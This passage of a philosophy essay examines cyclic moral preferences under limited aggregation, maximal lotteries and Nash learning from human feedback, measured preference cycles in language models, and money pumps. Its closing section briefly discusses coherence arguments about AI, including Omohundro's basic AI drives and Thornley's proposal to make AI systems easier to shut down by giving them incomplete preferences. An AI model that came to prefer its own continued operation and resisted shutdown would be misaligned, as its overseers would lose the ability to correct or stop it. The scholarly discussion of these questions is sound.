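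Germain Kreweras introduced this idea in work published in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of game to language models. It proposed learning a model of pairwise preferences and then computing its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Each strategy is a *policy*, which gives the probability of every response to a prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits a different paper with considering this learning problem first.

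Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning leads to a maximal lottery, assuming that indifferent judges choose at random. They also trained Gemma with a method of this type. On the cyclic preferences, the model named each colour about 33 per cent of the time. In the example with five voters, it chose blue whether or not green was available.

Cycles in this literature come from disagreement among raters, not from how any one rater compares claims. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, assume that every rater has a strict ranking. If a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. In a simulation, about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among the six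 possible rankings produced a cycle. Under the random models that Liu and colleagues study, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

The judges in Mann's case all agree, and each reports the whole cycle. People with rankings couldn't do this, because a ranking can agree with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle. In a population of such people, average support for the three verdicts therefore can't exceed two-thirds. The judges' agreement matters for the case for a lottery. When people disagree, a lottery lets each faction get its way some of the time, but this is no reason for an agent with one settled moral view to randomize.

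Another argument for the lottery appeals to welfare. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues about how much average utility a method can lose by relying only on pairwise choices. The loss is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers. When raters' choices are very sensitive to differences in utility, the worst-case loss of an unrestrained reward-based method is at least about twice that of the maximal lottery, which comes close to the best possible guarantee. But maximizing average utility is a form of full aggregation, so the result gives a limited aggregationist no reason to use the lottery.

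### Two lotteries for Mann's case

If only wins count, every victory has a margin of 1. Each option beats one alternative and loses to the other, so the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a one-third chance each.

The result is very different with the margins calculated earlier from the strengths of the claims: 900 for B over A, 99,000 for C over B, and 100 for A over C. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between *the other two*. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio 99,000 to 100 to 900, which gives 99 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.9 per cent. To check that no option beats this mixture, multiply each margin by the probability of the option that wins or loses by it:

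| Opponent | From A | From B | From C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| B | −891 | 0 | +891 | 0 |
| C | +99 | −99 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with every option, so nothing beats it.

Oddly, the agent becomes less likely to choose C as the number of headaches it would cure rises. If C cured a billion headaches instead of a million, its chance would fall from 0.9 per cent to 0.0009 per cent, and the chance of saving the life would rise to 99.999 per cent. C would then beat B by so much that a much smaller chance of C would be enough to offset B's win over A.

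An AI system that learned from ordinary verdicts wouldn't arrive at this lottery, because judges report which option wins but not by how much. If they always gave the same verdicts, Nash learning would give each option a one-third chance. If they sometimes wavered, each margin would be the share of verdicts for one option minus the share for the other. For example, if they chose B over A and C over B 60 per cent of the time, but A over C 90 per cent of the time, the margins would be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. The lottery would then give B a two-thirds chance and A and C one-sixth each. B's chance is the highest because it depends on how consistently the judges put saving the life (A) above curing the headaches (C). This is closer to what Mann wants, but the agent still has a one-in-six chance of curing headaches while someone dies.

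Adjusting the margins can't remove that chance completely, because C's probability is proportional to the margin of B over A, which is above zero as long as the injuries outweigh the death. Liu and colleagues likewise note that the equilibrium for any cycle of three responses must give each one a positive probability. The problem doesn't arise in Mann's later case, where C prevents 999 injuries and also cures the headaches, because C beats both alternatives and the maximal lottery selects it with certainty.

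### Can a life depend on the draw?

Heitzig's *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* suggests turning a lottery into a choice rule by accepting every option with a nonzero probability. In Mann's original case, this permits all three options, just as Brown's rule does, so Mann's objection to that rule applies here too. A small chance of curing the headaches also adds up over many decisions. An agent that faced this case 10,000 times and used the 99 per cent lottery would cure headaches about 90 times instead of saving someone's life.

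One could defend the lottery on the ground that it is better for the dying person than Mann's rule. If the agent prevents the injuries, the dying person is certain to die. The lottery gives him a one-third chance of survival in one version and a 99 per cent chance in the other, so it would be strange for him to demand that the agent choose B instead.

But he could demand a different lottery. Suppose the agent moves C's 0.9 per cent chance to A, so that A has a 99.9 per cent chance and B still has 0.1 per cent. If the strength of a claim to a chance is the chance multiplied by what is at stake, his claim to this change has a strength of 0.9, and each person with a headache has a claim of 0.0009 against it. The ratio is 0.001, the same as when A and C were the only options, so the headaches still don't count and the agent should make the change.

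Horton's first finger-snapping case doesn't help the lottery here. The headache is certain to go away and the death is extremely unlikely, so the claim against death becomes very weak while the claim to headache relief keeps its full strength, whereas moving probability from C to A affects both claims in proportion.

The new lottery isn't stable either. If the agent moves A's entire share to B, the dying person loses a claim of 99.9, but a hundred people gain claims of 9.99 each. These are relevant and add up to 999, so the agent should prevent the injuries for certain. And C beats B. The same steps work for any lottery:

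1. If C has any chance, the agent should move it to A.
2. If C has no chance but A has some, the agent should move A's chance to B.
3. If B is certain, the agent should switch to C.

When limited aggregation applies to people's chances, every lottery loses to some other lottery. The maximal lottery is unbeaten only if the agent averages the margins from the three original contests. Averaging lets a win over B make up for a loss to A, and limited aggregation gives no reason to allow this.

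Judging claims by final outcomes instead of people's chances doesn't make the lottery easier to defend. If the draw selects C, the agent can still save the dying person, but would have to tell him that he must die because of a random draw in which headaches had a share. People often accept a draw when their claims are equally strong, but here the headaches don't count against his claim at all.

If the agent excluded C before the draw, there would be nothing left to randomize, because B beats A. Someone who accepts limited aggregation therefore has little use for a maximal lottery in the case that seemed to call for one.

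### Cycles in language models' own choices

Language models also produce cycles that nobody deliberately taught them. We can compare how often they do so with a chooser who tosses a fair coin for each pair. Three pairs give eight equally likely patterns of verdicts, and two of these are cycles, so this chooser would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triplets.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that, when judging long answers to questions, GPT-4o produced cycles 4.7 per cent of the time, Llama-4 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5 15.3 per cent. All three produced fewer cycles than coin tosses would, though the margin was not wide for Gemini-2.5.

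More capable models seem to produce fewer cycles. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models a choice between two tasks and had them start work on the one they picked. When the tasks were Quora questions and some synthetic ones, models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have a smaller share of cyclic triplets (correlation −0.67).

Some of this arises because several models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second, which alone can create cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation for the questions was −0.60. For a separate set of professional tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they regard choices that depend on position as incoherent too. That is reasonable for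 predicting how a model will behave, but a cycle caused by the order of the options is not evidence about the model's values.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tried to separate real structure from noise. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and moral dilemmas in which a runaway car must kill one kind of person or another. The models saw each pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings. Chawla and colleagues then tested a condition stricter than the absence of cycles. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should pick X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A model can violate this without producing a cycle, so the rates of violation aren't comparable with the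 percentages above.

Every model violated the condition on every task more than a single noisy ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. Some violations were true cycles, as when GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model behaves as if it had several consistent rankings and used one of them each time. A statistical model with up to five rankings generally predicted new choices at least as well as one with a single ranking, and the improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. On this account, the cycles come from disagreement between rankings, as they do among human raters, but the disagreement is within one model.

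None of these studies tests whether a model follows limited aggregation, because none varies the strength of people's claims and the number of people on each side. A direct test would present Mann's three pairs to a model many times, in both orders and with different wording. If the model gave the three verdicts of limited aggregation more than two-thirds of the time on average, and sampling error couldn't account for the excess, then no mixture of rankings could explain its choices. Such a model would be incoherent by Wang and colleagues' measure, but a defender of limited aggregation would say that all three of its verdicts were correct.

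## Money pumps and other ways to exploit the agent

A *money pump* is a series of choices that leaves an agent with something worse than she could have kept, even though her rule permits each choice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first example, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. A candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship because of the pay, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because of the prestige, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each switch. After three switches, he has his original offer and is $60 poorer.

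### A pump in welfare

The same thing can happen without money. Suppose an agency provides a service to three people, and a contractor offers to reorganize it. The options are those from Brown's cycle, with each person's level listed in order: *a* = (1, 1.5, 2), *b* = (1.5, 2, 1) and *c* = (2, 1, 1.5). A fourth option, *a*′ = (0.99, 1.49, 1.99), is *a* after the contractor's fee. The agency starts with *a* and follows ARC with a threshold of 0.6.

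| Offer | Gain | Losses | Ratio of loss to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* instead of *a* | person 1: 1 | persons 2 and 3: 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| *b* instead of *c* | person 2: 1 | persons 1 and 3: 0.5 each | 0.5 |
| *a*′ instead of *b* | person 3: 0.99 | persons 1 and 2: 0.51 each | about 0.515 |

Every ratio is below 0.6, so the losses never count and the agency must accept all three offers. It ends with *a*′, which is worse than *a* for everyone. Under full aggregation, the agency would refuse the last offer, because the losses add up to 1.02 and the gain is only 0.99.

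The contractor could charge more, since any fee below 0.0625 per person keeps the ratio in the last row under the threshold. He could also start again from *a*′, with *b* and *c* lowered by the same 0.01. The ratios don't change, so a hundred rounds would bring the three people down to 0, 0.5 and 1.

Privitera uses the money pump against ARC. She notes that Voorhoeve doesn't say how demanding his theory is, but argues that if morality requires people to do the right thing even when it takes a moderate sacrifice, ARC will sometimes require them to make sacrifices for nothing. A defender might answer that morality doesn't require anyone to keep paying for switches, but that doesn't help with the welfare version, where the loss falls on the people whose claims the agent is weighing.

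### An agent who sees the pump coming

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who sees where the trades are leading can simply refuse one. This matters because a pump proves little if it relies on the agent's ignorance. As Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, points out, even a perfectly rational person can lose to someone who knows more. So suppose the agent knows every offer in advance and uses *backward induction*, which means working out her last choice first and then reasoning back to the present. In the welfare pump, she reasons as follows:

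1. If she reaches the last offer, she will accept *a*′ instead of *b*.
2. So if she accepts *b* at the second offer, she will end up with *a*′, and if she refuses, she will keep *c*. Person 1 gains 1.01 from *c* and the others lose 0.49 each, which is too little to count. She will refuse.
3. So if she accepts the first offer, she will end up with *c*, and if she refuses, she will keep *a*. Since *c* beats *a*, she accepts.

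The agent makes one trade and stops. With slightly different preferences, she would refuse even the first trade. Rabinowicz shows that this kind of pump never works against an agent who reasons backwards. Such an agent correctly predicts where a trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that outcome to what she has.

This defence assumes that the offers end when the agent refuses one. Rabinowicz therefore imagines a persistent exploiter, who repeats any offer the agent refuses. In a welfare version, the exploiter has three rounds, the trades must happen in order, and each trade lowers everyone's welfare by 0.01.

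| Trades made | Final option | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a* | 1, 1.5, 2 |
| 1 | *c* less 0.01 | 1.99, 0.99, 1.49 |
| 2 | *b* less 0.02 | 1.48, 1.98, 0.98 |
| 3 | *a* less 0.03 | 0.97, 1.47, 1.97 |

Each row beats the one above it, since one person gains 0.99 and the other two lose 0.51 each. The agent will therefore accept whatever the exploiter offers in the last round. She foresees this in the second round and accepts, because she prefers to end up one row further down the table than refusing would leave her. In the first round, she accepts for the same reason, since accepting leads to three trades and refusing to two. She foresees the result and still makes all three trades, which leave everyone 0.03 worse off than if she had refused throughout. Rabinowicz proves that the same happens with any number of options in the cycle and any number of rounds.

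Gustafsson points out that pumps of this kind work only if the agent trusts herself to choose rationally later, even after an irrational choice. Suppose she expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will wrongly refuse the others and stay with *c*, but that if she refuses it, she will go on to reach *b*. Since *b* beats *c*, she refuses and escapes the pump. Her expectations are consistent, because she predicts later mistakes only if her first move is a mistake. Rabinowicz thinks that in a short series she could dismiss an earlier mistake as isolated. Perhaps she could, but it is hard to see why rationality would require her to.

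### Paying at the start

Gustafsson avoids this weakness with the *Upfront Money Pump*, which he and Rabinowicz devised together. It also works in Mann's original case, with the illustrative strengths from earlier sections. The agent plans to prevent 100 serious injuries (B). An exploiter will make up to three offers, and the first one she accepts is final:

1. Prevent only 11 of those 100 injuries.
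2. Save one person from death (A).
3. Cure a million headaches (C).

If she refuses all the offers, she carries out her original plan. She would accept the last offer, because the headaches outweigh the injuries. When offered the chance to save the life, she would therefore be choosing between that and curing the headaches, and she would save the life. So at the start she is in effect choosing between preventing 11 injuries and saving one life. The injuries add up to 110 and the life counts for 100, so she accepts the first offer. She leaves 89 people to suffer serious injuries that she could have prevented without making anyone else worse off.

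Gustafsson's example involves only a small payment, though he shows that a longer series can raise it above a million dollars. Under ARC, three offers are enough for a large loss, because B beats A by a wide margin and the exploiter can take nearly all of that margin.

This pump works even if the agent doesn't trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose she could reach the last offer without having chosen irrationally. She would then choose rationally and accept the headaches. She could have predicted this, so refusing to save the life was irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Now suppose she could reach the offer to save the life without having chosen irrationally. Refusing it would be irrational, so she would accept it. She could have predicted this too, so refusing to prevent the 11 injuries was irrational, which is again a contradiction. The only rational course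 is therefore to accept the first offer.

The argument needs one controversial assumption, which Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent may face and where they lead. Under this assumption, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. By the time the exploiter offers to cure headaches, she can no longer save the life, so having turned down that option doesn't affect what it is rational for her to choose now.

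### How much of the tree is the menu?

For an agent who uses menu-wide relevance, everything depends on what she treats as the menu. She could apply the rule to this series of offers in three ways:

| What she compares | 11 injuries | One life | Headaches | What she ends up doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each offer, only the outcomes of accepting and refusing that she predicts | accepts | – | – | prevents 11 injuries |
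| At each offer, every outcome still available | refuses | refuses | accepts | cures a million headaches |
| All four outcomes, once, at the start | refuses | refuses | refuses | prevents 100 injuries |

When all four outcomes are available, the headaches don't count. The original plan scores 1,000, preventing 11 injuries scores 110, and saving the life scores 100. If she chooses at the start and sticks to that choice, she avoids the money pump.

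If she compares the available outcomes afresh at each offer, she avoids the money pump but does something arguably worse. She refuses to save the life because she plans to prevent 100 injuries. Once she can no longer save the life, the headaches count again, so she cures them instead of preventing the injuries. She ends up letting someone die and curing headaches, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

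Gustafsson calls this *naive choice*, which means picking the best plan without asking whether one will later depart from it. It doesn't always avoid pumps either. In the welfare pump, an agent who chooses from the uncovered set may aim for *b*, since *a*′ is the only option that rule excludes. But *a* is no longer available by the time she has *b*, so the rule no longer excludes *a*′, and she may accept it.

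Voorhoeve's way of describing options offers her a justification for treating the whole tree as one menu. Curing headaches when one could have saved a life is a different option from curing them when no life was at stake, and it ranks below preventing the injuries. If "could have" covers the offer she has just refused, she should refuse to cure the headaches too. This seems right, because if respect for a dying person forbids curing headaches instead of saving him, it also forbids turning him down first and curing the headaches a minute later.

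Gustafsson argues that caring about a lost opportunity for its own sake is irrational, because the opportunity is a sunk cost. But he allows agents to care about some features of how an outcome came about. A mother who has one treat for two children may prefer to toss a coin and then give the treat to the winner. He explains that she cares about fairness, and that a fair distribution is a different outcome from an unfair one. A defender of ARC can say the same about an outcome in which someone dies to spare others headaches.

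The reply is less convincing for the welfare pump, which involves no dying person, because it is much less clear why passing over *a* at the start should change the comparison between *b* and *a*′. If past opportunities count, the agent also has to decide how far back to look, because if a life she could have saved last year still counts, headaches will almost never be relevant.

### Keeping to a plan

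The philosopher Edward McClennen defends *resolute choice*, a policy on which an agent makes a plan at the start and carries it out even where she would have chosen differently without it. This requires an outcome worth planning for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle *benign* if the agent can still make a rational choice from all the options in it, and *vicious* if she can't. Mann, Brown and Voorhoeve all treat moral cycles as benign. If Parfit is right that every option in a cycle is wrong, these cycles are vicious and resolute choice doesn't help.

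Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks less attractive once we ask how it works. Suppose the exploiter is now offering to cure the headaches. If the agent still thinks she ought to accept, then refusing goes against her own judgement. If adopting the plan has changed her judgement, she has escaped only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. If adopting the plan has made her unable to accept, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, then she has used an option that the original problem didn't include. She might also have come to care about keeping to her plans, but Gustafsson thinks that merely having decided to do something gives her no reason to do it.

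These objections are stronger against pairwise relevance than against menu-wide relevance. Under pairwise relevance, the headaches outweigh the injuries throughout, so refusing to cure the headaches goes against a verdict the agent still accepts. But if she treats the whole tree as one menu, she never judged that she ought to cure the headaches in this situation, so she overrides no judgement by refusing. She and Gustafsson disagree about whether the life still matters once she has turned down the chance to save it.

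Rabinowicz takes a middle position. He thinks a resolute agent still faces the same problem, since she makes a fresh decision at each offer and could depart from her plan. But he regards resoluteness as a useful form of self-control, which people have to different degrees, and not as a requirement of rationality. He compares an agent over time to a couple who share their money. The wife ranks *y* first, *x* second and *z* third, but her husband prefers *z* to *y*. An exploiter can charge her to swap *x* for *y*, charge him to swap *y* for *z*, and then charge her to swap *z* for *x*. The couple ends up with *x* again and less money, although neither of them has cyclic preferences or acts irrationally.

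The comparison helps a defender of cyclic verdicts less than it seems to, because the couple loses money by disagreeing. The agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout, as Gustafsson stresses in reply to a similar defence, so one would expect her to coordinate with herself.

### Decoys and the order of comparisons

Other people can also exploit a menu-dependent rule without trading. Under ARC, a health official who is about to spend her budget on curing headaches (C) must switch to preventing serious injuries (B) once a life-saving operation is on her list, even if she doesn't fund it. A clinic that treats serious injuries could therefore get the budget by proposing the operation, even though it expects her to reject it.

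The decoy doesn't have to save a life. With a threshold of 0.005, a headache of strength 0.1 stops counting as soon as someone has a competing claim above 20. A single claim below 1,000 won't outweigh the injuries, so any one claim between 20 and 1,000 will work as a decoy. The trick also works in reverse. If the operation is already on the list, a group that campaigns for headache patients can win the budget by getting it removed.

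The official can guard against a fictitious decoy by checking whether the operation is possible, but this doesn't help if the decoy is real. A defender of ARC could say the clinic has then done nothing wrong, since it has told her about a claim she ought to consider. But the clinic chose which true proposal to make, and it chose this one for its effect on her choice between two other options that it left unchanged.

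The same decoy works against Mann's own rule here, though not in her case with 999 injuries. Full aggregation is immune to it. Under Brown's rule, the decoy makes all three options permissible, so the clinic gains a chance of success but no guarantee.

Someone who controls the order of comparisons has even more power. An agent without foresight who compares the options in Mann's cycle two at a time always ends up with the last one. Foresight doesn't protect her, because the person in charge only has to use a different order:

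| Desired winner | Option to put last if she lacks foresight | Option to put last if she has foresight |
|---|---|---|
| A (save one life) | A | C |
| B (prevent 100 injuries) | B | A |
| C (cure a million headaches) | C | B |

To get a farsighted agent to cure the headaches, for example, he has her compare A with C first, and then the winner with B. She sees that A would lose to B, while C would beat B. So she is in effect choosing between B and C, and she picks C, even though she thinks that saving a life takes priority over curing headaches.

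With a fourth option, preventing only 11 of the 100 injuries, he can lead an agent without foresight to a plainly wasteful result. He has her compare B with C, then the winner with A, and then the winner of that comparison with the fourth option. She chooses C over B, A over C, and the fourth option over A. But B, which she rejected in the first round, would have prevented the same 11 injuries and 89 more. Gustafsson notes that voting theory contains a construction similar to the Upfront Money Pump. The agent's best protection is to insist on seeing the whole menu before comparing any options.

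### What exploitability proves

Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter that few officials will ever meet a contractor who knows their relevance threshold. He assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on which situations she happens to face, so one possible money pump is enough to show that they are irrational. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes David Lewis making a similar point about people who would accept bets that guarantee them a loss. Lewis says the trouble is that these people value the same transaction in two contradictory ways, not that bookmakers might take their money.

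In an earlier article, Gustafsson tried to expose the flaw without any trades. He asked what the candidate should do when offered a choice among all three professorships, since whichever one the candidate picks, he prefers another. Levy replies that the candidate's preferences between pairs need not settle what he prefers when all three are available. This reply fits menu-wide relevance well. An agent who prevents the injuries when all three of Mann's options are available has no reason to wish she had cured the headaches, since the headaches don't count on that menu. The reply doesn't fit pairwise relevance, because the headaches still defeat the injuries under that rule.

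Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes them irrational, because preferences and beliefs can have good grounds even when they make a person exploitable. He gives the example of someone who has reason to expect that she will be brainwashed into doubting a hypothesis. She now thinks the hypothesis would be 75 per cent likely even if she later came to think it only 50 per cent likely. A persistent bookmaker can profit from this, roughly by selling her a bet on the hypothesis for 15 now and buying it back for 10 after the brainwashing. Yet her present opinion is sensible. He admits the analogy is imperfect, since a person with cyclic preferences doesn't expect her judgement to deteriorate.

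A moral rule rests on its pairwise verdicts, and a pump doesn't show that it is right to let someone die in order to cure headaches. But the bad result of a pump also matters morally. At the end of the welfare pump, each of the three people can say that the agency could have left her better off without making anyone else worse off, and nobody has a competing claim. If agents must justify their choices to each person, they can't dismiss that complaint. The complaint is an objection to applying the rule to each offer separately, however, and an agent can stop doing that without giving up any verdict about a choice that really does stand alone.

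Rules without cycles can be exploited in other ways. For example, someone who credibly threatens to injure a hundred people can extract a payment from an agent who minimizes total harm. But the blackmailer has to be able to hurt people, while someone running a money pump only has to make offers.

### Coherence arguments and artificial agents

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems able to improve themselves would tend to become rational in the economist's sense, acting to maximize expected utility (the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Other writers have supported this prediction with *coherence arguments*, which aim to show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation or needless loss. If these writers are right, a system trained to give cyclic verdicts might stop giving them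 as it became more capable.

Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because it will avoid exploitation, and concludes that the argument fails. One difficulty is that the argument makes a prediction about machines, which depends on the situations they will actually meet and the other defences they have. Gustafsson is defending a requirement of rationality, so he needs only a possible money pump. A system could refuse to deal with exploiters, or follow a fixed policy of never completing a pump. A developer can also commit a system to a plan before any offers arrive. Even if Gustafsson is right that this changes the decision problem, that gives the developer no reason to avoid it.

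Much of the dispute concerns agents with incomplete preferences, like the agent described earlier who can't say whether serious injuries fall above or below a fixed boundary. She doesn't rank saving lives against preventing injuries, whatever the numbers. Suppose she is about to save three people from death. She may switch to preventing 100 injuries, and then to saving only two of the three people. Her preferences permit both switches, but together they let one more person die with no benefit to anyone.

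She could protect herself by refusing the first switch, since it can lead to a worse outcome than the one she has and can't lead to one that she ranks higher. But Gustafsson has a pump that exploits exactly this caution. Applied to her case, it consists of four offers, and the first one she accepts is final:

1. Save two of the three people.
2. Save one of the three people.
3. Prevent 100 serious injuries.
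4. Prevent 99 of those injuries.

If she refuses every offer, she saves three people. At the last offer, which is to prevent 99 injuries, she might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the earlier offer to prevent 100 injuries, she might prevent only 99, and she can't get any outcome that she ranks above preventing 100. Because she is cautious, she would accept that offer. When the exploiter offers to let her save one person, she is therefore choosing between that and preventing 100 injuries, and she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, which is to save two people, she might save only one, and again she can't get any outcome that she ranks above the one she refused. She therefore accepts the first offer and saves two people instead of three, so one person dies needlessly.

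Elliott Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows such agents must suffer these losses. They can adopt a simple policy of never choosing an option that ranks below one they have already turned down. After refusing to save two people, the agent won't save just one, and after refusing to prevent 100 injuries, she won't prevent just 99. She can safely refuse every offer and save all three people without ever acting against her preferences. Gustafsson would object that it isn't irrational to prevent the 99 injuries once the chance to prevent 100 has gone. But a developer only needs the system to be able to follow the policy, whether or not rationality requires it.

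Thornley wants to make AI systems easier to shut down by training them to have incomplete preferences, so that they don't prefer to operate for a longer or shorter time. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), however, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences can often do better by committing in advance, and that such commitments tend to make their preferences complete.

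Thornley's policy gives much less protection to an agent with cyclic preferences. It works against the Upfront Money Pump in Mann's case, where it stops her from curing headaches after she has refused to save a life, but she must then prevent the injuries even though she thinks the headaches outweigh them. The policy fails against other series of offers. Suppose an exploiter first offers to save the life, then to cure the headaches, and finally lets her choose between preventing 100 injuries and preventing 11. If she refuses to save the life, the policy forbids her to cure the headaches, and once she has refused to cure the headaches, it forbids her to prevent any of the injuries. So she has to save the life at the start, although preventing 100 injuries beats saving the life.

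An agent with gaps in her preferences but no cycles can always avoid this trap. She can aim for an option that no alternative in the tree defeats, and the policy will never forbid it. In a cycle, every option loses to another, so whichever one she aims for, an exploiter can first offer the option that defeats it and wait for her to turn it down.
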